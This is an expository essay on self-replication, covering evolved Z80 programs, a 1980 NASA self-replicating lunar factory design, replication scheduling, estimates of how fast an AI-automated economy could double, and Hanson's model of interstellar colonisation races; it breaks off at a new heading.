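The July 2026 study by Cicala and colleagues uses 524,288 Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. The programs are divided into 32 groups, each with its own square grid and a polynomial to evaluate, such as 2n or n³ + n² + n. Eighteen of the polynomials are linear, ten are quadratic and four are cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials need loops of repeated addition.

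In every epoch, each program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes changed at random. The system then tests programs on three whole numbers between 0 and 15. Getting all three right raises a program's chance of interacting from 0.3 to 1, minus a small penalty for running time. A program's partner is usually a neighbour on the grid, but 5 percent of the time it can come from any group.

Passing the test can therefore more than triple the number of interactions a program starts, but has no other benefit. The program still has to copy itself once an interaction begins. A program that evaluates its polynomial perfectly but cannot copy itself will eventually be replaced by one that can.

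The first replicators to spread filled all 32 bytes with copying code. These Load–Push replicators are named after two Z80 instructions. "Load" puts two bytes into a register, a small store in the processor, and "push" writes them to memory, starting at the far end of the partner's half and working backwards. In the standard version, the two bytes are the codes for another load and push, so the program writes out pieces of itself. It has no loop, so it needs a long chain of load–push pairs to make a full copy.

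A later type needs only four bytes. Two set the destination to the start of the partner's half, and the other two are LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The program doesn't need to set the source register, which already starts at zero, where the program begins. The remaining 28 bytes can contain anything.

The population solved fewer tasks as the Load–Push programs spread, because they displaced programs that could do the arithmetic. The number of tasks solved recovered and then grew as the LDIR programs took over. This order appears in averages over 100 runs.

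In this world, a payload takes up space rather than time, and how much it hinders copying depends on the copier. In a Load–Push program, each byte of arithmetic displaces a byte of copying code, and a chain with a gap no longer makes a full copy. LDIR copies all 32 bytes whatever they contain, so 28 bytes of arithmetic slow it no more than 28 bytes of junk. Computation in an LDIR program therefore needs to bring only a slight gain in interactions to survive, and the researchers offered a large one.

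### Why the compact copiers won

LDIR programs also took over when the researchers removed the tasks, but more slowly. Without tasks, every pair the system selected interacted, so these populations had more opportunities to copy than those with tasks. LDIR programs still took over more slowly in them, which strengthens the case that the tasks sped up the takeover.

The compact programs had a second advantage that did not depend on the tasks. Cicala and colleagues took a standard version of each replicator, changed a random byte, let the program copy itself, and repeated this for one, four or eight rounds. They ran 100 trials of each. LDIR programs kept working most often at every stage. Load–Push programs did worst, and a third type, based on the LDD instruction, came in between.

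The number of working bytes in each copier predicts this order. The standard LDIR copier has 4, the LDD copier has 11, and the Load–Push copier has 32. If any change to a working byte were fatal, 88 percent of LDIR programs, 66 percent of LDD programs and almost no Load–Push programs would survive one mutation. After eight mutations, 34 percent of LDIR programs, 3 percent of LDD programs and almost no Load–Push programs would survive.

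The LDD copier came from a further control experiment. A four-byte replicator is possible only because the Z80's designers included an instruction, LDIR, that does most of the copying, like the Commodore PET's command for printing programs. The researchers therefore disabled LDIR and two related instructions. They left LDD, which copies a single byte, so a program that uses it has to build its own loop.

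Programs with such loops evolved and took over much later than LDIR programs had, and did so consistently only when there were tasks to solve. Without tasks, the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs, ten times the length of the main runs. The tasks thus mattered most when the better copier was harder to find. The result does not depend on LDIR alone, although even LDD does part of the copying for the program.

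### Charging for running time

A program that passes its test interacts with probability

1 − C·k/512

where k is the average number of steps it ran during the test, 512 is the maximum, and C is a charge that the researchers set. At the usual charge of 0.3, a successful program that never stops running interacts with probability 0.7. At 0.7, the highest charge they tried, it would do no better than a program that failed.

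Over 800 runs, higher charges led to shorter running times. Programs acquired a halt instruction that stopped them as soon as they had produced the answer. The charge did not affect how often they solved tasks, so the time saved came from steps they did not need.

In a minority of runs, programs also behaved differently in the test than in interactions. The test puts its input in a register that always starts at zero in an interaction, and this input is non-zero in 15 cases out of 16. Some programs began halting only when the register was non-zero, so they kept running in interactions, where they had a partner to overwrite.

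Two of the quadratic programs that Cicala and colleagues analysed also skipped copying during the test, where it has no lasting effect because the system discards the second half of the memory afterwards. In the test, the processor reads the copying instruction's two bytes as part of an address. In an interaction, it jumps back into the same code at a different byte, so it runs those two bytes as the copying instruction. Skipping the copying saves 32 to 46 steps, which, with the usual penalty for steps, raises the chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points.

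### What it costs to carry a copier

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the system makes the copies by overwriting the second program with an exact duplicate of the first, so programs can use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. The researchers ran each version 2,000 times. Both versions solved the linear tasks in most runs, but their results differed on the harder tasks.

| Tasks | Solved when programs copy themselves | Solved when the system copies them |
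| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | about 50–60% of runs | over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

Lack of room probably explains little of the gap for quadratic tasks, because one program in the second version computes n² in nine bytes, and adding a four-byte copier would still leave more than half the program empty. Errors are a more likely cause. When programs copy themselves, a mutation in the copying code can garble the offspring, and a program can damage its own bytes during the test. The second version removes both problems, so the comparison measures the whole burden of maintaining a copier, including these errors.

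In some programs, copying is a step in the calculation. One program that computes n³ first copies itself into the empty half of the memory, and its loop then jumps back and forth between the original and the copy, so removing the copying code would also break the computation. Similarly, a program from a larger experiment with 64 tasks evaluates n⁶ + n² + n within 32 bytes, using its own copy as a list of addresses to jump to.

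Solving the harder tasks also depended on contact between groups. When all partners came from the same group, programs solved only linear tasks. Populations in which all 524,288 programs worked on one polynomial also did poorly, solving at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Giving credit for near misses didn't help. Solutions to hard tasks usually descended from programs that had solved easier ones in other groups, much as simpler functions led to EQU in Avida.

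### One energy budget

In the July study, computing well uses up nothing that a program needs for copying except space. In the September 2026 study, *Tapes Together Strong*, computing and copying draw on the same limited supply of energy. The 16,384 programs are again 32 bytes long and start out random. Each receives 24 units of energy per epoch and can save up to 255 units from one epoch to the next. Every instruction uses one unit, whether it computes, copies or does nothing useful.

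Both programs in a pair now run at once, each on its own processor. A program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. A program with 200 units paired with one that has 157 therefore has a 56 percent chance of going first, and the odds change after every step.

The researchers also added an instruction called STEAL, which takes a set amount of energy from the partner but gives only 80 percent of it to the program that runs it. They assume that copying uses 11 units, because they could write an 11-byte replicator by hand. If STEAL takes 16 units, a program's energy changes as follows over one interaction.

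| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| Program steals | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

A program gains 12.8 units by stealing, whatever its partner does. Yet if both programs steal, each ends up with 9.8 units instead of the 13 it would have had if neither stole. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Standard models predict that stealing will spread if partners meet at random and cannot remember one another, as in the basic version. In the experiments, however, stealing fell to low levels at every size of theft tested, including when programs could set the size themselves.

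The figure of 11 units is too low for at least some of the programs that evolved. The paper prints a step-by-step record of a program copying all 32 of its bytes, using one unit of energy for each. Replacing 11 units with 32 lowers every entry in the table by 21. The dilemma remains, because the differences between the entries are unchanged. But two programs that each made a full copy in every epoch would lose 8 units each time instead of gaining 13, so the table is a poor guide to how much energy honest programs can save.

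### Why stealing stayed rare

The paper's main explanation is that thieves run out of energy. Two programs without savings have 48 units between them. If a thief steals δ units with each of the 11 writes it needs for a copy, each write uses one unit and each theft destroys 0.2δ. The pair's energy runs out before the copy is complete if

48 < 11·(1 + 0.2δ)

which happens when δ is above about 16.8. The system then cuts the joined programs apart with the copy unfinished.

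This calculation describes a different thief from the one in the table. A program that steals 16 units once and copies itself uses or destroys only 14.2 units, far less than 48. The result also depends on how many units the programs start with. If both partners start with the full 255, δ has to exceed about 227 before they starve. The limit therefore applies mainly to programs that start with few units and steal repeatedly.

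To test the explanation without mutation, the researchers put working replicators in 1 percent of a random population and the STEAL instruction in another, independently chosen 1 percent. They then ran the system for a million epochs. Thieves stayed below 20 percent. Stealing also dropped sharply when the size of a theft rose from 16 to 32 units, as the limit predicts.

A broader set of runs fits less well. The researchers combined six sizes of theft with four levels of efficiency, from 25 to 95 percent, and ran each combination ten times. They also shortened STEAL from two bytes to one, so that it would arise more easily and mutation would be less likely to break it.

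| Size of theft | Average share of thieves |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 7.5% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

The researchers conclude that wasteful stealing cannot be the whole explanation. If starvation were the main cause, thieves should have stayed rare once thefts were large. They fell to 7.5 percent at 24 units per write but were back at 30 percent at 64, although by the paper's formula a theft of 64 would starve a poor pair at three of the four levels of efficiency. Efficiency itself made no clear difference. Thieves averaged 21 percent of the population when only a quarter of the stolen energy reached them, and 20 percent when 95 percent did.

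They suggest that the order of events also matters, and illustrate this with a simpler model of 1,000 agents that either steal or don't. The agent with more energy is more likely to overwrite the other. Thieves take over if energy is compared after the theft, because the energy they have just stolen helps them overwrite others, while honest agents take over if it is compared before. When agents inherit the order of events along with their behaviour, honest agents dominate as long as two thieves together do not gain energy.

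It is unclear how well this model fits the Z80 programs. Their energy changes after every instruction, so a theft improves a thief's odds immediately. This is closer to the version of the model in which thieves win. The model shows that timing can decide the outcome, but not which timing the evolved programs use.

In the printed record, a thief loses in another way. It starts with 157 units against its partner's 200 and steals twice, which puts it ahead by 179 to 165. By then, its partner has overwritten the first STEAL instruction. When the thief's processor loops back to the start of the program, the new code sends it to a halt instruction, and the partner then copies itself over the whole program. The researchers picked out this example, so it shows that such a defence is possible but not how common it is.

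A simpler reason for a program not to steal energy is that when it overwrites its partner, the new copy keeps whatever energy the partner had left, which was 177 units in the printed record. A successful replicator that first steals 16 units is therefore taking them from its own offspring, and 3.2 of them are lost in the transfer. Stealing helps its lineage only if the extra speed makes the copy sufficiently more likely to succeed. A program that would probably have copied itself anyway does better not to steal.

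### Uneven energy and shared tasks

The researchers also tried a grid on which some places received much more energy than others, instead of giving every program the same income. When programs met random partners from across the whole grid, they remained simple and short of energy. When they met only their neighbours, replicators arose in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones, and the population ended with much more energy.

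The researchers also report that the local populations evolved more complex code, but part of the difference may come from a single program taking over more completely. Their measure of complexity compares how varied the individual bytes are with how far the whole population can be compressed, and it rises when one program has filled the population with copies of itself. In an earlier comparison with equal incomes, programs that met only their neighbours scored higher on this measure and were also more alike.

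In the last set of experiments, programs could earn energy by computing. Each location had a fixed number b, and in every epoch each program received a random number x. A program could solve a solo task by computing x + b, or a joint task by computing x + y, where y was its partner's number. The joint task took more steps because the program had to read y from its partner. Programs could get free energy only when their stored energy had fallen below a threshold, for example a quarter of the maximum.

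Programs solved fewer tasks as the threshold rose and free energy became easier to get, since with enough free energy a program could copy itself without solving any. Computing spread when it was the main way to get energy for copying, as expected from the condition g > s/(1 − s).

The rewards for the two tasks formed a second dilemma. Two programs that both solved the joint task received 144 units each, and two that both solved the solo task received 120 each. If one solved the solo task and the other the joint task, the solo solver received 168 and the joint solver 48. When only programs with less than a quarter of the maximum energy received free energy, programs came to favour the joint task, and stealing rose temporarily before falling. Joint solutions were more common when programs met only their neighbours. They became much rarer when the researchers stopped supplying the partner's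 number and programs had to find their own way to pass it on.

The ceiling of 255 units weakened this dilemma for richer programs. A program with at least 111 units would reach the ceiling with the joint reward of 144, so if its partner solved the joint task, it had almost nothing to gain from the extra 24 units for the solo task. The inheritance of energy also weakened the dilemma. A program that overwrote its partner passed the partner's energy to its own copy, and the pair gained 288 units if both solved the joint task, compared with 216 if one solved the joint task and the other the solo task.

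### How far the results generalise

*Tapes Together Strong* classes a program as cooperative if it copies itself without stealing. Such a program still overwrites its partner, and if it succeeds, its copy gets the partner's energy. The paper acknowledges that this kind of cooperation is not harmless, but defends the label on the grounds that not stealing preserves energy for later computing. Not stealing does preserve the energy, but the program that had it may no longer exist. The experiments mostly show that selection can favour replicators that don't waste energy while competing, and are weaker evidence that replicators come to avoid overwriting one another.

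Stealing did spread in one variant, where the program with more energy always ran first and free energy was capped at 128 units, so stealing was one of the few ways to get more. With thefts fixed at 16 units, a large part of the population came to steal. The researchers included this variant to show that low rates of stealing were not built into their system, and it does. It also shows that changing who runs first and limiting free energy can together reverse the main result.

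The researchers also chose the other settings. They tried energy incomes from 12 to 64 units and settled on 24, because programs starved when the income was too low and had all the energy they needed without interacting socially when it was too high. They left out stealing without losses because it would have removed the dilemma. The rule for whose energy is used also matters. In a version without stealing, the researchers took the energy for each operation from the program whose memory it used, and some replicators evolved to do their copying from inside the partner's half, which used the partner's energy.

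Every program in these worlds can read and rewrite its partner's code, which the paper lists as a limitation. A program that could protect its memory would be safe from being overwritten, and one unable to overwrite others would have to find empty space for its copies.

The programs' fixed length of 32 bytes matters most for whether computing survives. Unlike Spiegelman's RNA, they cannot copy themselves faster by becoming shorter. A program that lost its arithmetic would still fill 32 bytes, and LDIR would take just as long to copy it. In the July study, therefore, there was little selection pressure to remove a payload once the copier was compact. If the programs could change length and shorter ones copied faster, the same arithmetic would have to meet the s/(1 − s) condition.

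Agüera y Arcas is an author of all four papers, and they use closely related systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. The best-supported finding is the change from Load–Push to compact copiers, because it appeared with and without tasks and the mutation tests give a reason for it. The explanation of why stealing is rare is less certain, because the paper's own runs with larger thefts do not follow the starvation limit.

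## The self-replicating lunar factory

The Google programs are given their processors and memory, but a factory on the Moon would have to make everything it needed from soil and sunlight. A team of engineers designed such a factory during a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980, and Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

In the plan, a spacecraft lands a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Robots take a year to unpack it into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across. The factory runs on 1.7 megawatts of solar power and produces 100 tonnes a year, either as another factory or as other products.

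| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical processing | Separates soil into minerals and elements | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity from a roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Mobile robots | Install and repair machines | 4 |
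| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Put parts together, store them and move them | 2.1–3.2 |
| Transponders | Help robots find their position | 1 |

The total is 63 to 146 tonnes, and the team estimated that it would need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could expect to launch that much, and partly because some machines do not shrink well. For instance, a plant that extracts elements with acid has to weigh about a tonne. The team began by setting a replication time of one year as a design target, then sized the machines to meet it.

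The factory runs on 1.7 megawatts, so a year's work uses about 150 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of factory, ten times the energy needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium on Earth. Each working year is scheduled to take two calendar years, presumably because the solar cells are in darkness for half of each lunar month. A computer memory of about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, holds the description of the factory and its site, and is the counterpart of von Neumann's tape.

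### Closure

Von Neumann's floating machine picks finished parts out of a lake, but the lunar factory starts from soil. Its designers therefore had to check that it had what they called full closure, the ability to provide all the matter, energy and information that a copy requires. The factory must be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough to finish on time.

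Adding a machine to make a missing part can create a need for other parts. If the factory cannot make ball bearings, the designers can add a machine that does, but the factory must then make that machine's parts too. If each part on the list, including the new ones, adds an average of m parts, and m is below 1, the complete list is 1/(1 − m) times as long as the original. A list of 10,000 parts grows to 20,000 if m is 0.5 and to 100,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. We know the list can end because people already make all their machines with other machines, but Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines can be.

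Materials raise a similar problem. For each element, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make a kilogram of product:

R = O/(E·I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the process recovers, which the team set at 93 percent. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium but has only about 14 parts per million of copper. A product that is 30 percent aluminium therefore needs less than 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram, while one that is just 1 percent copper needs about 750. The factory can extract several elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest R determines how much it has to dig.

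| What the factory makes | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| The mix of materials Americans used in 1968, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A fuller mix, based on US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil is enough for 90 percent closure. The team estimated that closing the remaining 10 percent multiplies the amount of soil that must be dug by between ten and a thousand. It kept its own figure down to 45 kilograms by designing the factory to use common elements. The factory makes its wire from aluminium, for example, and insulates it with spun basalt.

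The alternative is to import whatever is hardest to make. Earlier studies of space factories had reached 90 to 96 percent closure, with the rest coming from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 96 percent closure, every new 100-tonne factory needs four tonnes of these parts, so rockets that deliver 100 tonnes a year can supply only 25 new factories a year. The population can double annually until it reaches about 25, and after that it grows by 25 a year, however fast the factories work. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) also treats growth with imported modules as a useful intermediate stage, provided that planners account for the imports.

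Chips are the standard example of a vitamin part because they weigh very little but need specialised machines and very pure materials. The 1980 team wanted the factory to make all its own parts, so they included a chip plant, which Freitas and Merkle estimated would weigh 7 tonnes and use 20 kilowatts. The low estimate for the whole fabrication sector is only 137 kilograms, so it cannot include such a plant. The chips of 1980 were far simpler than today's.

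Missing information is easier to supply, because radio signals weigh nothing. The team considered letting people on Earth run the factory by remote control while it made all its own parts.

The team also proposed a much easier demonstration, in which a robot arm assembles a second arm from about two dozen ready-made subassemblies. The first arm then copies its software onto a diskette, inserts it into the new robot's computer and presses the start button. Freitas and Merkle report that the team expected this to take five years and cost $5 million to $50 million. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University achieved a significant part of it about 22 years later, using Lego robots made from four complex parts. Such robots show that a machine can assemble a copy of itself, but they avoid nearly all of the closure problem because people supply the parts.

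### When to stop building factories

Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that the factory should grow until its capacity matches demand, then switch to production, and grow again if demand rises. It could also grow and produce at the same time, but they prefer separate phases if switching means rearranging large parts of the factory.

The table below follows their schedule for two switching dates. The seed spends its first working year unpacking. After that, each factory makes each year either one copy of itself or 100 tonnes of other products.

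| End of working year | Factories, switching after year 6 | Total output (tonnes) | Factories, switching after year 10 | Total output (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 6,400 | 128 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 12,800 | 512 | 0 |
| 11 | 32 | 16,000 | 512 | 51,200 |
| 12 | 32 | 19,200 | 512 | 102,400 |

The owner who switches later makes no products in the first ten years, but her total output overtakes the other owner's about three months into year 11. Switching later is therefore worse if she needs the products by the end of year 10.

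Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years, but these are working years, equal to twenty calendar years. The estimate also assumes that all the factories work together on one copy at a time, which multiplies their number by about 2.7 a year. If each factory builds its own copy, their number only doubles each year, and output after the same time is 51,200 tonnes a year.

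Even the slower schedule is much faster than not copying. Freitas and Merkle describe an earlier NASA working group, which calculated that a 100-tonne plant that could not replicate would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. On the 1980 team's schedule, thirteen doublings followed by a little over a year of production would finish the job in about 15 working years, if the factory could make solar cells as fast as it makes itself.

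Ralph Merkle had earlier pointed out that a device that could only copy itself would not be very valuable. He saw copying as a way to make useful things cheaply, as Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Von Neumann's machine would pass his test, but Langton's loops would not. The lunar factory can also provide computing. Freitas and Gilbreath note that after the factory had grown a thousandfold, its computers would have a total of 34 terabytes of memory, which they expected to have many uses. But this memory would be free for other work only when the factories did not need it.

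### Scheduling inside the factory

The 1980 team fixed the replication time in advance, but in a real factory it would depend on which jobs can run at the same time. Pugatch (2014), in *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication*, studies this with a method engineers use to plan large projects. Some jobs cannot start until others finish. The longest chain of such jobs is the critical path, and adding machines cannot finish the project sooner than that chain allows.

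Suppose a factory takes four months to refine materials for a copy, six months to build the machines and two months to copy the instructions. If it does these steps one after another, each copy takes twelve months. If it starts with enough refined materials and machines in stock, it can do all three steps at once and finish in six months. It must also rebuild its stocks as it goes, because the parent and its offspring each need a full stock to start the next round.

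Copying the instructions faster would now save no time, because building the machines takes longest. The factory would finish sooner if it moved capacity from copying and refining to building. If capacity can move freely, all three jobs can finish together after four months. Pugatch calls a factory balanced when its different kinds of production take about the same time.

To estimate how many machines of one kind the factory needs, Pugatch adds up the time their jobs take, divides by the length of the critical path and rounds up. If the welding adds up to 20 months and the critical path is six months, the factory needs at least four welders. It should also have some spares, because jobs vary in length. With enough machines and materials, the copy will finish as early as the critical path allows, even if each machine simply takes any available job as soon as it is free. However, extra machines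 take up space and resources, and keeping every machine busy can use up materials that other jobs need.

Random delays also make a copy take longer on average than its individual jobs, because the copy isn't finished until the last job is. If three jobs each have an equal chance of taking five or seven months, each takes six months on average. But the copy takes seven months unless all three jobs take five, so it averages 6.75 months.

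The lunar factory's warehouse holds stock so that assembly can continue when production slows or stops. Paving may be on the critical path when the seed unpacks, since five robots need a full working year to lay the floor. If so, faster assembly robots would do little to speed up completion.

Pugatch applies the model to *Escherichia coli*, which makes proteins, copies its DNA and processes food at the same time. The cell balances these activities partly through feedback. For example, excess tryptophan, a building block of proteins, blocks the first enzyme in the process that makes it.

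The model predicts how doubling times vary from cell to cell. Pugatch compared this prediction with about 80,000 divisions of bacteria growing in rich food, where cells doubled every 21 minutes on average. The predicted curve fitted well after Pugatch adjusted its position and width, but less well for a smaller set of 1,500 divisions in other conditions. Pugatch concludes that the bacteria schedule their replication optimally, but the good fit is weak evidence for this because it does not rule out a bottleneck. When one of Pugatch's simulations slowed a single step fourfold, the doubling times still followed the same type of curve. Pugatch suggests testing mutants that coordinate DNA copying badly, whose doubling times should depart from the predicted curve.

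### How fast could industry double?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a whole economy in which machines do all the work could double its physical output roughly every year. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, already exists and can control robots. He also assumes that production methods stay as they are today, except that machines replace the workers.

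His calculation uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and what equipment it owns. With only one industry, the growth rate would be

g = (1 − a − d)/k

where each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of supplies and d dollars of worn-out equipment, and requires k dollars of equipment in place. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and k is 0.8, the economy grows at 0.5 a year and doubles in about 17 months. With many industries, the calculation finds the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together, as in von Neumann's model of an expanding economy.

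*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's series, notes that other estimates assuming full automation are similar, including one by Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) for the research group Forethought. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from the current US economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery for the fastest growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets production methods change to suit cheap robot labour but still uses existing or older technology.

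| Case | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Today's methods, with factories running at emergency rates | 1.2 years |
| The same, with factories running every hour of the week | 9 months |
| Emergency rates, with people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |
| Methods adapted to robot labour | 4–8 months |
| First doubling of energy output, starting from today's economy | about 4 years |

The first three rows allow for construction delays and more expensive mining. Delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose machines produce their own value in new machines twice a year, but each new one takes six months to install. The growth rate then solves

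g = 2·e^(−g/2)

which gives a doubling time of about seven months. Making the machines ten times as productive cuts this only to about ten weeks, because everything still has to wait for installation. Without the delay, the doubling time would fall from about four months to less than two weeks.

Part 3 also finds that the highest possible growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Companies replaced workers with machinery, which made each worker more productive but gave the economy more machinery to reproduce. If robot labour is cheap, some older methods would allow faster growth. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would also allow faster growth, because a long-lived machine does most of its work after the economy has grown many times larger.

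Some estimates give faster growth because they consider only part of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a robot could pay for itself in less than six months, and suggests that the number of robots could at first double within months. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. But payback time measures only how soon the owner can afford another robot. Other industries still have to supply the metal, electricity and chips, and their equipment takes much longer to reproduce.

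*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cites living things such as duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours. This shows that fast physical replication is possible, but duckweed does not have to make steel or computer chips. In a comment on Part 3, an engineer suggests making everything five times smaller, which he estimates would cut a machine shop's doubling time to about five weeks. The 1980 study is a reason for caution because many of the subsystems in its design were already close to the size at which they stop shrinking in proportion.

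### Metals, energy and chips

Mining is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. As producers use up the best deposits, they must process more rock per tonne of metal. Part 1 estimates that with an economy ten times as large, mining copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. The estimate is less reliable for even larger economies, because extracting copper from ordinary rock could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. One commenter calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, though manufacturers would use less of them as prices rose.

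Energy is a larger constraint. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. That estimate may be too short, because he agreed with a commenter that four hours of battery storage is not enough to make solar power reliable.

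Chips raise the vitamin problem again, since an economy that cannot expand its chip factories has to import chips or wait for them. Several commenters on Part 1 thought chip production would hold back growth, perhaps after the first few doublings. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of all equipment, but he had not examined the question in detail and accepted that his industry categories might hide the problem. Even if chips cost little, a shortage could limit growth because robots cannot work without them.

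There is also no record of robots reproducing themselves on an industrial scale. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) therefore models robot production by human-run industry separately from robots making more robots. It fits the first process to published scenarios for 2025 to 2050 and treats the second as hypothetical.

One objection, raised in a post sharing Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, is that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The growth rates assume that owners reinvest most of what they produce, and one commenter asked why they would if nobody wanted that many goods. Binder answers that competition would give them a reason. If two countries start equal and can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, then after two years one that reinvests everything will have about twice the output of one that reinvests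 half. After ten years it would have about 55 times as much, although its people would have consumed none of what it produced.

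## Self-replicating probes and the race for the stars

On Earth, rival countries can negotiate over how fast they grow. Groups spreading between the stars would find this much harder, because messages could not travel much faster than the fastest probes. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how such groups would behave if nobody owned the stars ahead of them. His colonists face the same choice as the owner who copies first and computes last, but they are racing each other rather than working to a deadline.

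### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A self-replicating probe, or seed, lands at an empty oasis and turns the local material into a colony, which later builds and launches more seeds. Colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to build, how fast and how far to send them, and how well to protect them. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, nothing travels faster than light, and whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it.

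The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to a distance x is

G = R(s)/(C·A)

where R(s) is what the colony owns after s years of growth, less the fixed cost of its launching equipment, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip on average. Faster or tougher seeds cost more. If a generation takes T years, including the flight, the colonists advance at an average speed of x/T.

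Every oasis at the front of the wave is empty. If each colony there could deliver two surviving seeds, some colonists could leave a little earlier or aim a little further, lose more of their seeds, and still have descendants. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out. The only colonists left at the front are those whose plans give the largest possible x/T while keeping G at 1, which means that on average only one of a colony's seeds founds another colony, however many it launches.

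The example below uses invented numbers. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the survivors fail every ten light-years.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds the colony can build | Distance at which one survives (light-years) | Average speed (share of light speed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 16 | 40 | 0.222 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 120 | 0.273 |
| 300 | about 1 million | 200 | 0.286 |
| 400 | about 17 million | 240 | 0.273 |
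| 600 | about 134 million | 270 | 0.237 |

Colonists do best to leave after 300 years. Those who leave after 100 have too few seeds to go far, and those who stay for 600 waste time on a colony that has nearly stopped growing. With a constant failure rate, the best time to leave is when the colony's current growth rate has fallen to its average since landing. Hanson proves a related result, that colonists at the front never launch until local growth has begun to slow. He infers that such colonists would not leave our solar system until its economic growth slowed.

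If a colony must send a trillion ordinary seeds for one to arrive, it needs to send only a million that fail half as often per light-year, or a thousand that fail a quarter as often. It is therefore worth using up to a million times the resources to build a seed that fails half as often.

In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind the front find more of the oases occupied. They stay longer at each oasis they settle, accept worse ones, and put more resources into finding out which are still free. They still want to catch up, so they leave behind anything that grows too slowly to help.

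### Spending what nobody owns

A colony that saved its star's resources for later would lose the stars ahead to others. Those stars are the commons in Hanson's title. Anyone may use them and nobody can reserve them, so colonists spend what they have on getting there first.

A simple contest shows how wasteful this can be. Two groups each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. Each does best to spend half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy equally, as they would have if both had spent the same tiny amount.

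The result depends on how much using more resources improves a group's chances. Near light speed, large increases in energy save little time. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy and shortens a trip of 100,000 light-years by 910 years. Going on to 99.99 percent more than triples the energy again and saves only another 90 years. But if the first to arrive takes everything, a 90-year lead is enough to win, so colonists might use the extra energy anyway.

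Even so, the race need not use up much of a star. With perfectly efficient equipment, launching a million one-tonne seeds at 99.9 percent of light speed would use about five seconds of the Sun's output. If each seed also carried the best possible rocket fuel for stopping, the launches would use just under four minutes of that output. A colony that captured all of a Sun-like star's light for 300 years would use about three parts in a hundred million of the light it emits over ten billion years. The race could use much more if colonists had a fast way to turn the star's mass into energy.

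Hanson's model predicts that the colonists leave a lot of resources behind, though he does not estimate what share they would burn. He compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He therefore argues that such a wave could have passed our region long ago, even though a survey of 230 Sun-like stars found that nearby matter intercepts less than 1 percent of each star's light. The model also predicts signs that astronomers could look for, including a distant wall of colonisation and a local shortage of resources that support fast growth.

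He points out that this explanation is weak because a second, slower wave could live on what the first left behind. If the second wave started from the same place at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would have covered less than half the first wave's volume by any given date. Unless it was that slow, colonists with different aims might by now have used many of the resources that we see lying idle.

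### Holding on to a star

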